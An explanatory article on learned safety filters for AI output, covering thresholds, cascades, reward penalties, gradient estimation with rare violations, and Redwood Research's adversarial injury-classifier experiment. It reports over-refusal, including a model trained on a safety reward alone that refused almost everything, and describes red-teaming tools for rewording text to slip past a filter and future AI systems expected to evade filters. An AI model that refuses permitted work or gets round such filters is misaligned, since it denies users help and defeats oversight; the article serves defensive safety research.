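# Learned safety filters that search for and penalise rule-breaking outputs of AI systems

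## What a learned safety filter is

A learned safety filter is a trained model that judges whether an AI system's output breaks a rule. Developers use these filters in chatbots and other AI products to block or replace outputs that break the rule, or during training to penalise the system for producing them. Researchers also call them classifiers, guard models, guardrails or monitors. Widely deployed examples include OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard series. Because a filter learns its rule from examples, it makes mistakes. Much of the research consists of finding those mistakes before users or attackers do, and retraining the filter on them.

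### The rule and its stand-in

The generator, written π, is the system being judged. It takes a prompt x and produces an output y, usually with some randomness, so one prompt can lead to many outputs. The constraint is the rule that every output must meet, and c(x, y) equals 1 when y breaks it and 0 otherwise. The filter gives a score f(x, y) between 0 and 1 for how likely a violation is, and labels an output a violation when its score exceeds a threshold t. Together, the score and threshold form a classifier, a model that sorts outputs into classes, which here are violation and acceptable.

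Developers need f when c is too slow or expensive to run on every output in deployment. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) explicitly assumes this, and also assumes that developers can obtain c for selected examples during training. The paper tested a story generator that was not allowed to write about characters being injured, and c was the verdict of paid human readers.

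An assistant that writes medication summaries for patients might have two rules. A program can check the first, "never state a daily dose above the listed maximum", by finding the dose in the summary and looking up the drug in a table. For the second, "never encourage stopping prescribed treatment", somebody has to read the sentence and judge how a patient would understand it.

The first rule is easy to check only because it refers to a list. It is harder to judge whether a dose is safe for a particular person. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a benchmark for medication filters, gives the example of 400 mg of ibuprofen, which is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with kidney impairment or on warfarin. This is why c takes the prompt as well as the output. The health assistant in *ECHO* (2026) also combines fixed rules with a learned classifier, but applies them to incoming messages.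 It first checks for fixed text patterns, which takes under a millisecond, and the classifier then looks for clinically dangerous queries that contain no openly harmful wording.

The expensive judge can also be a model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, found that a large language model prompted with written rules was their most accurate detector of weapons-related text, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are bad with the share of bad items that are flagged. Running this model over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller fine-tuned model that scored 0.94.

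### Ten outputs and a threshold

Suppose the assistant is advising a patient on blood-pressure tablets and might write any of the ten sentences below. All ten pass the dose check. A pharmacist has judged each sentence against the second rule, and a filter has scored it. The sentences, verdicts and scores are invented.

| Output | Pharmacist's verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You can give these tablets up now that your blood pressure is normal." | violation | 0.93 |
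| "If the tablets make you dizzy, leave them off until you feel well." | violation | 0.71 |
| "If your face or throat swells, take no more and call an ambulance." | acceptable | 0.64 |
| "A herbal tea does the same job with fewer side effects." | violation | 0.55 |
| "Do not stop taking this medicine without asking your doctor." | acceptable | 0.46 |
| "Your doctor may lower the dose over several weeks." | acceptable | 0.31 |
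| "Most people find they can manage without it after a while." | violation | 0.22 |
| "Tell your pharmacist about any other medicines." | acceptable | 0.04 |
| "Store the tablets below 25 °C." | acceptable | 0.02 |
| "Take one tablet each morning with water." | acceptable | 0.01 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the filter flags the top four. One of these, the swelling warning, is a false positive, an acceptable output that the filter flags. The line about managing without the tablets is a false negative, a violation that the filter misses. Moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error tends to increase the other.

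| Threshold | False negatives (of 4 violations) | False positives (of 6 acceptable) | Violations among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 3 of 9 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 7 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 3 | 0 of 3 |

No threshold classifies all ten sentences correctly, because the swelling warning scores higher than two real violations. Fixing this would require a filter that ranks the sentences differently.

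*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two ways to choose the cut. The first maximises the sum of sensitivity (the share of violations flagged) and specificity (the share of acceptable outputs let through), which gives 0.5 in the example. The second starts from the lowest score among known violations, here 0.22, so it misses none of them but produces three false positives in six. It could still miss a new violation, which might score 0.1.

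Many developers set the threshold at 0.5, which seems to be a poor default. When *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) varied the threshold for two fine-tuned guard models, ShieldGemma 9B and LlamaGuard-3 8B, their F1 scores peaked at around 0.1. *Reading, Not Manipulating* (2026), which builds a detector for models that read images and text, sets the threshold at 0.4 to keep false refusals low and notes that an operator can change it without retraining. In that work, most of the unsafe combinations of image and text stayed easy to separate from benign requests across a range of thresholds, and the choice of threshold mattered mainly for the hardest kind.

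The right cutoff also depends on whose rule the filter is enforcing. The guard models in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) have a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On prompts from the Aegis dataset, the 4-billion-parameter version scores an F1 of 90.8 in strict mode and 76.3 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the same model scores 68.3 in strict mode and 80.7 in loose mode. The better mode differs because the people who labelled the two datasets had different standards for what counts as unsafe.

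### Three uses of one score

The most familiar use is at run time, between the generator and the user. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) put one filter on the prompt and another on the answer. The answer filter updates its score with every token (a word or piece of a word) and cuts the answer off once the score passes a threshold. The researchers trained both filters on synthetic examples generated from written rules about permitted and restricted content. The guarded system refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get round safeguards), compared with 14% without the filters. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary production traffic and needed 23.7% more computation.

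An extra 0.38% means 3,800 more refusals per million requests, and most people who send those requests want nothing harmful. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the figure to 0.05%, or 500 per million, with a cascade. A first filter that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more. A false positive at the first stage leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first threshold can be low. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tests a related design with two thresholds for the prompt's score. The system blocks prompts with high scores, admits those with low scores, and checks the generated answer when the score falls between the thresholds.

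A system need not refuse when the filter flags an output. It can discard the output and draw another from the generator until the filter accepts one (or, in some designs, switch to a known safe action, the fallback policy). Ziegler and colleagues did this, giving up after 100 attempts. If α(x) is the probability that the filter accepts a single draw, the user receives outputs from the distribution

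π⁺(y | x) = π(y | x) / α(x) when f(x, y) ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The filter removes rejected outputs and leaves the relative frequencies of accepted ones unchanged. Getting an accepted output takes 1/α(x) draws on average. If the assistant writes the ten sentences equally often, a threshold of 0.5 accepts six in ten and needs about 1.7 draws per answer, while 0.2 accepts three in ten and needs about 3.3. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, prove that π⁺ is the closest distribution to the original generator among all those that produce only accepted outputs. Their measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and here it equals −log α(x). A filter that rejects few outputs therefore changes the generator very little. However, accepted outputs can still break the rule, and at a threshold of 0.5 one in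 six accepted sentences breaks the pharmacist's.

A developer can also apply the filter earlier, to choose training examples. Lee and colleagues had a model answer a set of prompts, kept the answers that a guard model accepted, and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on them. The model complied with too many harmful prompts to yield enough acceptable answers, so for those prompts they added an instruction to refuse while generating the data. For the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate of harmful responses on the HarmBench test fell from 52.7% to 28.7%, while the average reasoning score fell only from 64.9 to 64.4. *STAR-S* (2026) keeps a sample when the model refuses a harmful request or complies with a benign one.

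Chen and colleagues intervened even earlier, removing documents before they trained the model. Their filter cut the model's accuracy on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed about a third of the model's margin over guessing. They saw no significant drop on the harmless tests. Adding their most accurate classifier as a second check made the result slightly worse, perhaps because real documents differ from the synthetic ones they had used to compare the classifiers.

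The remaining use is as a penalty in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things out and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. Training makes high-reward behaviour more likely. The model being trained is called the policy, and here the policy is the generator. If R(x, y) is the ordinary reward for a useful answer, the penalised reward is

R(x, y) − λ when f(x, y) > t, and R(x, y) otherwise,

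where λ sets the size of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues mention this kind of training as an option where resampling is too slow.

Using a safety filter as a training reward needs care, because a model can score well by refusing almost everything, which makes it useless as an assistant. In one experiment in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the generator received a reward of 1 when the guard model classified its response as safe and 0 otherwise, with no reward for usefulness. Its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Refusing or blocking legitimate requests is called over-refusal, and a filter used at run time can cause it too.

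### Filters and safety training

Most commercial generators have already had safety training, which is easy to confuse with filtering. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) divides safeguards into internal ones, which developers train into the generator, and external ones, in which a separate model monitors the text going in or out. Internal safeguards add no time or expense when the generator runs, according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). A developer can add an external filter to a finished system, but the extra model calls take time and money.

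They also fail differently. If a patient asks whether to stop taking blood-pressure tablets, a well-trained assistant can advise against it, explain the danger and suggest calling the doctor. A filter that blocks the question returns a stock refusal. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) measured this with filters placed in front of safety-trained models. When a filter blocked the question, the patient got a rejection without clinical guidance, which scored zero on one of the benchmark's measures, although the model behind the filter could have given a careful refusal. A filter's accuracy on its own is therefore a rather poor guide to how the combined system will behave.

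The usual argument for having both is defence-in-depth, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as several layers of independent safeguards, so that others remain when one fails. Safeguards can be more or less independent. Part of the filter that Cunningham and colleagues built is a linear probe, a very small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing). The probe takes almost no compute to run, and its signals complemented those of a separate classifier. But it is not a fully separate model, since it relies on the generator's own representation of the text.

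### The loop

Improving a filter, and then improving the generator with it, takes four steps that developers repeat.

1. **Search for failures.** People or models try to make the system go wrong so that developers can fix what they find, a practice known as red teaming. An input or output chosen because the model under test gets it wrong is an adversarial example. "Most people find they can manage without it after a while" is one for any threshold of 0.22 or higher.
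2. **Label them.** Someone with access to the true judgement c decides which finds are real violations. For the medication assistant that is the pharmacist, whose time limits how many examples the loop can use.
3. **Retrain the filter.** Training adjusts the filter's parameters, the numbers that determine its score, to reduce its error on the labelled examples. It relies on the gradient, a list of slopes showing how much the error would change if each parameter moved slightly, and shifts every parameter a small step downhill. Developers can weight the errors unequally: *ECHO* multiplies the cost of a missed unsafe query by 15. Steps 1 to 3 together make up adversarial training.
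4. **Penalise the generator.** The improved score enters the generator's reward, so that violations become rarer at the source.

After the fourth step, the generator produces different outputs. A filter trained on the failures that the red team collected earlier may be weak at catching new kinds of failure, so the search has to start again with the new outputs.

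## Why yes-or-no rules give a learner no gradient

The third and fourth steps of the loop both adjust parameters by following a gradient. This works directly for the filter because its score is a smooth function of its own parameters. It is harder for the generator because, by the chain rule, a parameter's effect on the verdict is the rate at which the output changes with the parameter multiplied by the rate at which the verdict changes with the output. When the rule is yes-or-no and the output is text, neither rate can guide the adjustment.

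### Two breaks in the chain

For example, under the rule "dose at most 40 mg", c is 0 up to 40 mg and 1 above it. The slope of c is zero at 39 mg, 41 mg and 400 mg, and undefined at 40 mg, where c jumps. If the assistant has written 400 mg, the derivative does not indicate that a smaller number would be better, since 390 mg breaks the rule just as much. A penalty that switches on when the filter's score passes a threshold is also flat on either side of that threshold. Developers can replace the step with a graded surrogate, but then they are training against something other than the rule.

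Sampling also breaks the gradient. The generator computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random. Suppose it gives "40" a probability of 70% and "80" a probability of 30%. A small change to a parameter might make these 69.9% and 30.1%, but the drawn token would nearly always stay the same, and when it did change, it would jump from "40" to "80". *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for this kind of problem. One family, pathwise gradients, traces a parameter's effect through the sample to the loss, so it does not apply when the loss has no derivative.

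### A gradient from verdicts alone

The violation rate is smooth even though the individual verdicts are not. In the example it moves from 30% to 30.1%. Fix the prompt, write p(y) for the probability that the generator produces y, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the generator's parameters. Then

∇E[c(y)] = Σ c(y) ∇p(y)

= Σ p(y) c(y) ∇log p(y), because ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y)

= E[c(y) ∇log p(y)].

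The last line contains no derivative of c. The generator's probabilities supply ∇log p(y), and the pharmacist only has to answer yes or no. To estimate the gradient, a developer draws some outputs, multiplies each verdict by ∇log p(y) and averages the results. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named this class of methods REINFORCE and proved that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average. The method is also called the score-function estimator because statisticians call ∇log p(y) the score, which is unrelated to the filter's score.

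The estimate can be very noisy. Suppose the generator has a single parameter, and the violation rate p is a logistic (S-shaped) function of it. The true slope is p(1 − p), or 0.000999 when p is 1 in 1,000. An estimate from one output is 0.999 if the output breaks the rule and zero otherwise, so its standard deviation is about 32 times the slope. Even after averaging over roughly 1,000 outputs, the typical error is still as large as the slope.

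### Smoothing the sampling step

Another group of methods changes the sampling step instead. Adding random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the generator's raw value for each token, then picking the token with the highest total, gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. Gumbel-softmax replaces the pick, which has no slope, with a smooth blend such as 90% "40" and 10% "80". A temperature setting controls how close the blend comes to a single token. Gradients pass through the blend, but according to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), they are unbiased for the loss on blends and biased for the loss on real tokens.

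Nobody can judge a sentence whose dose is a blend of tokens, such as 90% "40". The straight-through version, from *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), therefore uses a real token to compute the loss and the blend only to compute the gradient. This introduces its own bias. Suppose a filter scores "40" at 0.1 and "80" at 0.9. The true gradient depends on the difference, 0.8, but the straight-through estimate depends on the slope of the filter's score at the token drawn, where a confident filter is nearly flat. If that slope is 0.05, the estimate is about a sixteenth of the right size.

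Lowering the temperature gives low bias but high variance, according to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026). It may not remove the bias entirely. *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025) derives an error for the straight-through version that can persist as the temperature goes to zero. None of these methods helps with the 40 mg rule itself, because the slope of c is zero on both sides of the limit, so any estimate built on that slope is also zero. These methods need a smooth filter score, whereas the score-function estimator can work from the pharmacist's verdicts.

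### What rare violations cost

In the score-function estimate, an acceptable output contributes zero. If 1 output in 1,000 breaks the rule, the probability that a batch of 256 contains no violations is 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 77%. The gradient estimate from such a batch is zero, so generating and checking its outputs provides no information about how to avoid violations.

The problem is worse in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models. GRPO draws several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers receive the same reward, every difference is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then contributes exactly nothing to the gradient, leaving only the term that keeps the model close to its starting point, if the developer uses one. Bay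 and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such a group silent. If a share p of answers breaks the rule, a group of G answers is silent with probability

pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

For 16 answers and a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, that is about 98%, so only one group in 63 carries any signal.

Bay and Yearick also prove that, with yes-or-no rewards, a group's update is the contrast between its two kinds of answer multiplied by the standard deviation √(k(G − k)) / G, where G is the number of answers in the group and k is the number of violations. The standard deviation peaks at 0.5 when the group is evenly split, and one violation among 16 answers gives 0.24, almost half as much. A single violation is therefore quite informative, and the difficulty is getting one.

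The share of silent groups depends on the task. Bay and Yearick used a model's recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems to calculate that 44% of groups of 8 would be silent, as would 32% of groups of 16 and 17% of groups of 64. On 11.2% of the problems, the model got all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong. A safety rule that the generator nearly always obeys would produce many more silent groups.

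*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies, most of which suit maths better than rare violations. DAPO discards silent groups and draws replacements. This required 3.5 times as many samples in Bay and Yearick's simulation, but at 1 violation in 1,000 it would take about 1,000 answers to obtain one usable group. GRESO predicts which prompts will be uninformative and skips them. A prompt that produces one violation in 1,000 answers looks almost the same as one that never produces any, so GRESO could easily skip it. RL-ZVP builds a training signal from the model's uncertainty at each token, which doesn't measure danger to the patient.

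A group of answers also gives no gradient when every answer is a violation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, trained reasoning models on harmful prompts with a yes-or-no safety reward and found that half of the groups of eight were entirely unsafe. GRPO treats such a group the same as one that is entirely safe. If training also includes a bonus for varied output, as it often does, the bonus can spread probability across different unsafe answers without making any of them safer. The researchers observed this on difficult prompts, where the rate of unsafe answers stayed high while the answers became more diverse.

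On the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, none of the three existing fixes tested for identical rewards beat plain GRPO's average safety error of 15.5%, which combines harmful responses and over-refusal. The researchers' own system reached 1.9%, partly by training the model to imitate a safe reference answer to each harmful prompt. Without the reference answers it reached 4.7%, so they account for only part of the gain. Reference answers give the model an example of a safe answer when it has produced none, which comparisons within a group cannot do.

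### Baselines, risky prompts and importance weights

The oldest way to reduce the noise is to subtract a constant b, the baseline, from every verdict. This adds no bias, because ∇log p(y) averages to zero: Σ p(y) ∇log p(y) = ∇Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0. Williams requires only that b not depend on the output being judged. A baseline helps most when violations are common. In the one-parameter example, setting b to the violation rate removes all the variance when half of the outputs break the rule, but only about 0.2% of it when 1 in 1,000 do.

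GRPO's group average breaks Williams's condition slightly, because it includes the answer being scored. Bay and Yearick show that this only multiplies the differences by (G − 1)/G, which a larger step size cancels. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more, because it changes what the training optimises. It doubles the update for an evenly split group and roughly quadruples it for a group with one violation in 16. This extra weight on rare violations seems useful in safety training, but it also applies when the one flagged answer is a false positive.

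A developer can also choose prompts that are more likely to lead to violations. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds, as Bay and Yearick do, that the group gradient is largest when half the answers succeed. Suppose all the violations come from the 2% of prompts that ask about changing a dose, and the assistant breaks the rule in 5% of its answers to those. The overall violation rate is still 1 in 1,000. About 99% of groups of 16 answers give no gradient when training uses the ordinary mix of prompts, compared with 44% when it uses only dose questions.

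However, the developer is now minimising a different average, which may teach the assistant to refuse questions about doses. The developer can restore the original average by weighting the prompts. If dose questions make up half of the training prompts instead of 2%, each dose question should count 0.04 times and every other prompt 1.96 times.

Importance weighting applies the same correction to outputs. The developer draws answers from another distribution, q, that produces more violations, and multiplies each term by p(y)/q(y). The result is unbiased as long as q can produce every violation that the generator can. In the one-parameter example, one sample from a q whose answers break the rule half the time is about as informative as 1,000 from the generator.

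Weights can become very large for real texts, because the weight of a text is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the generator gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than q does, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. Mohamed and colleagues show that such ratios become highly skewed in high dimensions, and that rare large values cause high variance. Dividing the weights by their sum limits their size but introduces bias, as Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*.

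### Which step to blame

Even when a violation turns up, the verdict applies to the whole text. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so log p(y) is a sum over tokens, and c(y) multiplies every term of the sum. When the pharmacist rejects "Most people find they can manage without it after a while", the update pushes against "Most" with the same weight as against "without". Williams credited one final reward to every step of a multi-step task, and GRPO does the same with tokens. The estimate is still right on average, because "Most" also begins many acceptable sentences, but the words that didn't cause the violation add noise.

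An output can break a rule even when each step is acceptable alone. Suppose the daily limit is 40 mg and the assistant recommends 20 mg in the morning, at noon and at bedtime. The third dose takes the total to 60 mg. If nothing written afterwards can undo the violation, training can ignore the later tokens without adding bias, because the verdict is already fixed and a constant times ∇log p averages to zero. Training can't ignore them for a rule such as "never encourage stopping prescribed treatment", since a later "but only if your doctor agrees" might change the verdict.

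To divide the blame among the earlier steps, a developer can train a critic, a model that estimates the final reward from the text so far. Suppose the critic estimates a 2% chance of a violation before the first instruction, 5% after it, 30% after the second and 100% after the third. Each instruction's share of the blame is the increase that follows it, so the three shares are 3, 25 and 70 percentage points. However, the critic has to learn these chances from the same scarce violations.

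Restarting from a shared point avoids the need for a critic. For models that work through a task in several steps using software tools, *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) samples several next steps from the same history and compares their rewards, so any difference is due to that step. The method needs a verdict on each step, and a group whose rewards are all equal still provides no gradient.

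### Why the search has to be deliberate

The same low rate of violations also limits the filter's training data. A pharmacist would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 100 violations. The shortage gets worse as the generator improves, because there are fewer failures to learn from.

Zhao and colleagues measured this effect in the generator. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on one prompt and limited answers to two tokens so that they could calculate the exact probability of an answer containing a listed bad word. Standard reinforcement learning cut that probability quickly, then made little further progress. By then the generator rarely produced bad answers, and training directly lowers the probability of a bad answer only when the generator produces it.

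RePULSe instead trains a second language model to produce bad answers that the generator is still fairly likely to give. This model's target distribution is proportional to p(y)e^(−βr(y)), where p(y) is the generator's probability of answer y, r(y) is the reward, and a larger β puts more emphasis on the worst answers. An added training term lowers the generator's probability of the answers the second model produces. Unlike ordinary importance weighting, this term deliberately changes the objective. In the two-token experiment, the probability of a bad answer kept falling to a much lower level, with almost no difference in average reward.

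RePULSe also gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs on models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, although it updated the generator only half as often for the same number of samples. These models are small, their answers were at most 100 tokens long, and the researchers counted an answer as bad when a reward model scored it below a cutoff. They warn that at larger scale the second model, which they train to be harmful, could do damage if someone stole or leaked it. A generator that seldom fails to begin with also gives the second model little to learn from. RePULSe searches only answers to prompts the developer already has, so finding failures in such a generator may require new prompts.

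## Finding failures with people, paraphrases and gradients

People can invent prompts as well as outputs, so they can look for failures that a generator would almost never produce on its own. Ziegler and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used this ability to try to build a filter that never missed a violation. Their 2022 experiment used models that are small by today's standards, but it is still useful because it ran the search, labelling and retraining steps several times with human judges, and the team later explained in detail why it fell short.

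### The injury filter

The system received three sentences of a story and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. The generator was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model the researchers had fine-tuned on fan fiction. The filter was DeBERTa-v3-large, a 304-million-parameter model they fine-tuned on human labels. The rule was arbitrary, but they wanted one that contractors without special training could apply and that small models could learn reasonably well.

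Even this rule needed a careful definition. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to go by the most natural reading of the text. A completion broke the rule if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or showed that an existing injury was worse than the prompt suggested. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death counted. Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the researchers treated "unsure" as a violation in training.

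The initial training set had 166,210 snippets, each a prompt with its completion. Few random snippets contain injuries, so the researchers used rules of thumb to find more, such as looking for "sliced" near the name of a weapon but not near food. This brought the share of violations to 10%, compared with 2.4% in a random sample.

People could easily fool a filter trained only on these snippets, so the researchers ran three rounds of attacks, each using a different search method. After each round, labellers judged the results and the researchers trained a new filter on everything collected so far.

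| Training data | Snippets | Share with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Initial stories | 166,210 | 10% |
| Written by people | 1,492 | 46% |
| Paraphrased by a model | 12,514 | 21% |
| Rewritten by people with tools | 4,904 | 62% |

### Writing, paraphrasing and rewriting

In the first round, contractors typed a prompt and a completion into a web page that showed the filter's score. They could submit the snippet if it scored below 0.05 and they believed it described an injury. Ziegler said in an interview with Filan (2022), *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, that seeing the score helped contractors tell whether they were getting closer. A yes-or-no verdict would have been the same after every unsuccessful edit, and a flat rule causes the same problem for gradients.

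The researchers let contractors write sentences that the generator was very unlikely to produce. They did so partly because it was practical, but mainly because they expected future AI systems to deliberately try to get round their filters. They wanted to find every weakness in the filter, including those the current generator would never exploit.

Checking a snippet takes much less time than inventing one, so in the second round the researchers used GPT-3, a larger language model, to paraphrase the examples from the first. They discarded any paraphrase that the filter already flagged, continued until 5 to 10 paraphrases of each snippet had passed, and sent these to the labellers. Only 21% contained an injury, partly because fewer than half of the originals did, but that still gave about 2,600 real failures, compared with about 690 from the first round. A paraphrase usually keeps the idea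 of its original, so this method is better at producing more examples of known kinds of failure than at finding new kinds.

In the third round, contractors began with a snippet that contained an injury and edited it to lower the filter's score while keeping the injury. When a contractor clicked on a word, the interface listed plausible replacements from another language model, with those that lowered the score most at the top. For example, clicking on "sword" brought up "katana" and "axe", among others. The interface also highlighted the words most likely to affect the score. It found these by computing the magnitude of the gradient of the score with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.

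A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing a word is a large one. The highlighting could therefore suggest where to edit, while the ranked list showed how each replacement would change the score. The contractor still had to decide whether the new sentence described an injury. At first, labellers answered "yes" to only 40% of the rewrites, but this rose to 70% as the researchers gave contractors feedback. The researchers also tried training a language model to write the attacks, without much success.

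### What the filter gained

For the final comparison, Ziegler and colleagues trained four filters. The baseline had no adversarial examples, and each of the other three added the data from one more round. Every filter learned from 166,210 snippets, because the researchers removed an initial snippet for each adversarial one they added. Any difference between the filters would therefore come from the kind of data and not the amount.

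The researchers wanted the lowest threshold that would not noticeably harm the stories. They asked people to compare pairs of unfiltered completions, and used the answers to estimate how often people would prefer a completion that the filter accepted at each threshold to an unfiltered one. A rate of 50% would mean no loss of quality. They chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this rate stayed above 48%, which gave thresholds around 0.002, far below the common default of 0.5. In a separate check, people compared filtered completions with unfiltered ones and preferred the filtered ones 49.2% to 49.6% of the time.

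The filters rejected many acceptable sentences. An early version of the paper reports that they could reject a third of the generator's proposals with negligible loss of quality. The final version reports that they rejected about 25% of random snippets and 50–60% of the completions drawn during resampling. The resampling figure is higher because difficult prompts need more draws. This strictness barely reduced quality because a story can continue in many ways. A patient's question about stopping a medicine may have far fewer good answers, so the same threshold could reduce quality much more there.

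Ziegler and colleagues estimated that, on ordinary stories, filtering cut the share of unsafe completions from about 2.4% to 0.003% with the baseline filter and 0.002% with the final one. The difference between the two filters is not evidence of an improvement, because each missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious completions in the test set and the 95% intervals for their failure rates overlap (0 to 0.007% and 0 to 0.0056%). Nearly all of the measured reduction came from ordinary training and a very low threshold. Special testing methods are needed to put a useful limit on such rare failures.

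Adversarial training made a clearer difference to how long contractors needed to find a failure:

| Average time per failure | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline filter | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Final filter | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The final filter took about twice as long to fool as the baseline filter, with or without tools. The tools reduced the time by 35% for the baseline filter and 41% for the final one. These figures come from a controlled comparison and replace an earlier estimate of a tenfold speedup, which came from an informal trial with one contractor.

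At a failure rate of 0.003%, someone reading random outputs from the filtered system would need to read about 33,000 to find one failure. A contractor with the tools could find one in 13 minutes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the contractor could use sentences that the generator would never write, but they show that a low failure rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to how the filter handles deliberate attacks.

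The researchers also tested each filter on the attacks that had beaten the others. The final filter caught many of the attacks that had beaten earlier filters, but the attacks that beat the final filter worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that the final filter's remaining weaknesses were there from the start and that adversarial training created few new ones.

### Why the team was disappointed

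Ziegler told Filan that the results were "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for many more nines of reliability. In September 2022 the team admitted in Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that they had fallen "well short" of their aim and that their original blog post had been too positive.

One of the researchers later found a much worse failure. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tools, he produced a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The filter gave it a 0.10% probability of describing an injury, low enough to pass even the strict threshold. Most of the contractors' examples were much less direct. In one typical case, a character only hints that she saw someone slit a throat the day before.

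Much of this difference came from the instructions. Redwood Research had asked contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, which rewarded borderline cases. Redwood then trained the filter on those cases, and it remained weak against some obvious ones. The team suggested rewarding contractors for the most serious failures they could find.

The filter had also learned little from the attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, it classified more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as safe, although about two-thirds contained injuries. It could still catch many of the injuries with a threshold near 0.002, but only because even a score of 1% would then count as a violation.

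More worryingly for the main result, the team suspected that much of the gain came from the filter recognising traces of the attackers' tools. Rewriting a sentence word by word can leave it sounding odd, and a filter can learn to flag odd sentences without learning anything about injuries. Contractors who kept using the same tools would then need more time, as they did, while someone using another method might not. The doubled search time could therefore reflect either this effect or a real improvement.

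More frequent retraining might have helped. The researchers updated the filter only once while collecting the tool-assisted rewrites, and many contractors reused a few simple tactics. If the filter had been retrained after each of many small batches, it could have learned to stop each tactic early, forcing contractors to find new ones. Eventually the only attacks left would look like ordinary text. The team did not regard the experiment as proof that adversarial training fails, because their own choices could explain the weak results.

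They also questioned the task, because a small model may miss an injury when it doesn't understand the story, and a larger model's improvement would teach researchers little about deliberate misbehaviour. They proposed counting only vivid descriptions of injuries and training the generator itself. A model too weak to write such descriptions would almost never break the rule, and a model that could write them should be able to learn not to.

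### Searching inside the model

All three searches had to produce a piece of text that fooled the filter, which can be impractical even when a failure is known to exist. Ziegler and colleagues imagine a model that fails whenever a certain hash of its input (a number computed by scrambling the text) begins with 80 zeros in binary. Someone who inspected the model might discover this flaw but be unable to produce an example, since finding one by trial and error would take about 10²⁴ attempts. They suggest letting an attacker provide more general evidence that a failure exists.

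Latent adversarial training trains a model on attacks that change its internal activations partway through the computation, instead of changing the words. Unlike words, activations are continuous, so a gradient can guide the search for attacks directly. The method began with image classifiers. *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019) found that models already hardened against altered images still had vulnerable internal layers, and that training on attacks against those layers made the models more robust.

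To write the method down, split the model into two parts. The early layers, f, turn a text x into activations, and the later layers, g, turn activations into an answer. Let y be the correct answer and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. In the version that Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, apply to language models, the training problem is

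min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the model's parameters, δᵢ is the change to the activations for text i, and ε limits its size. Training alternates between the two halves of the formula:

1. Run the text through the early layers and add a small change δ to the activations.
2. Follow the gradient to make δ more harmful, bringing it back inside the limit whenever it grows too large. Repeat this several times.
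3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the parameters so that the model gives the right answer despite it.

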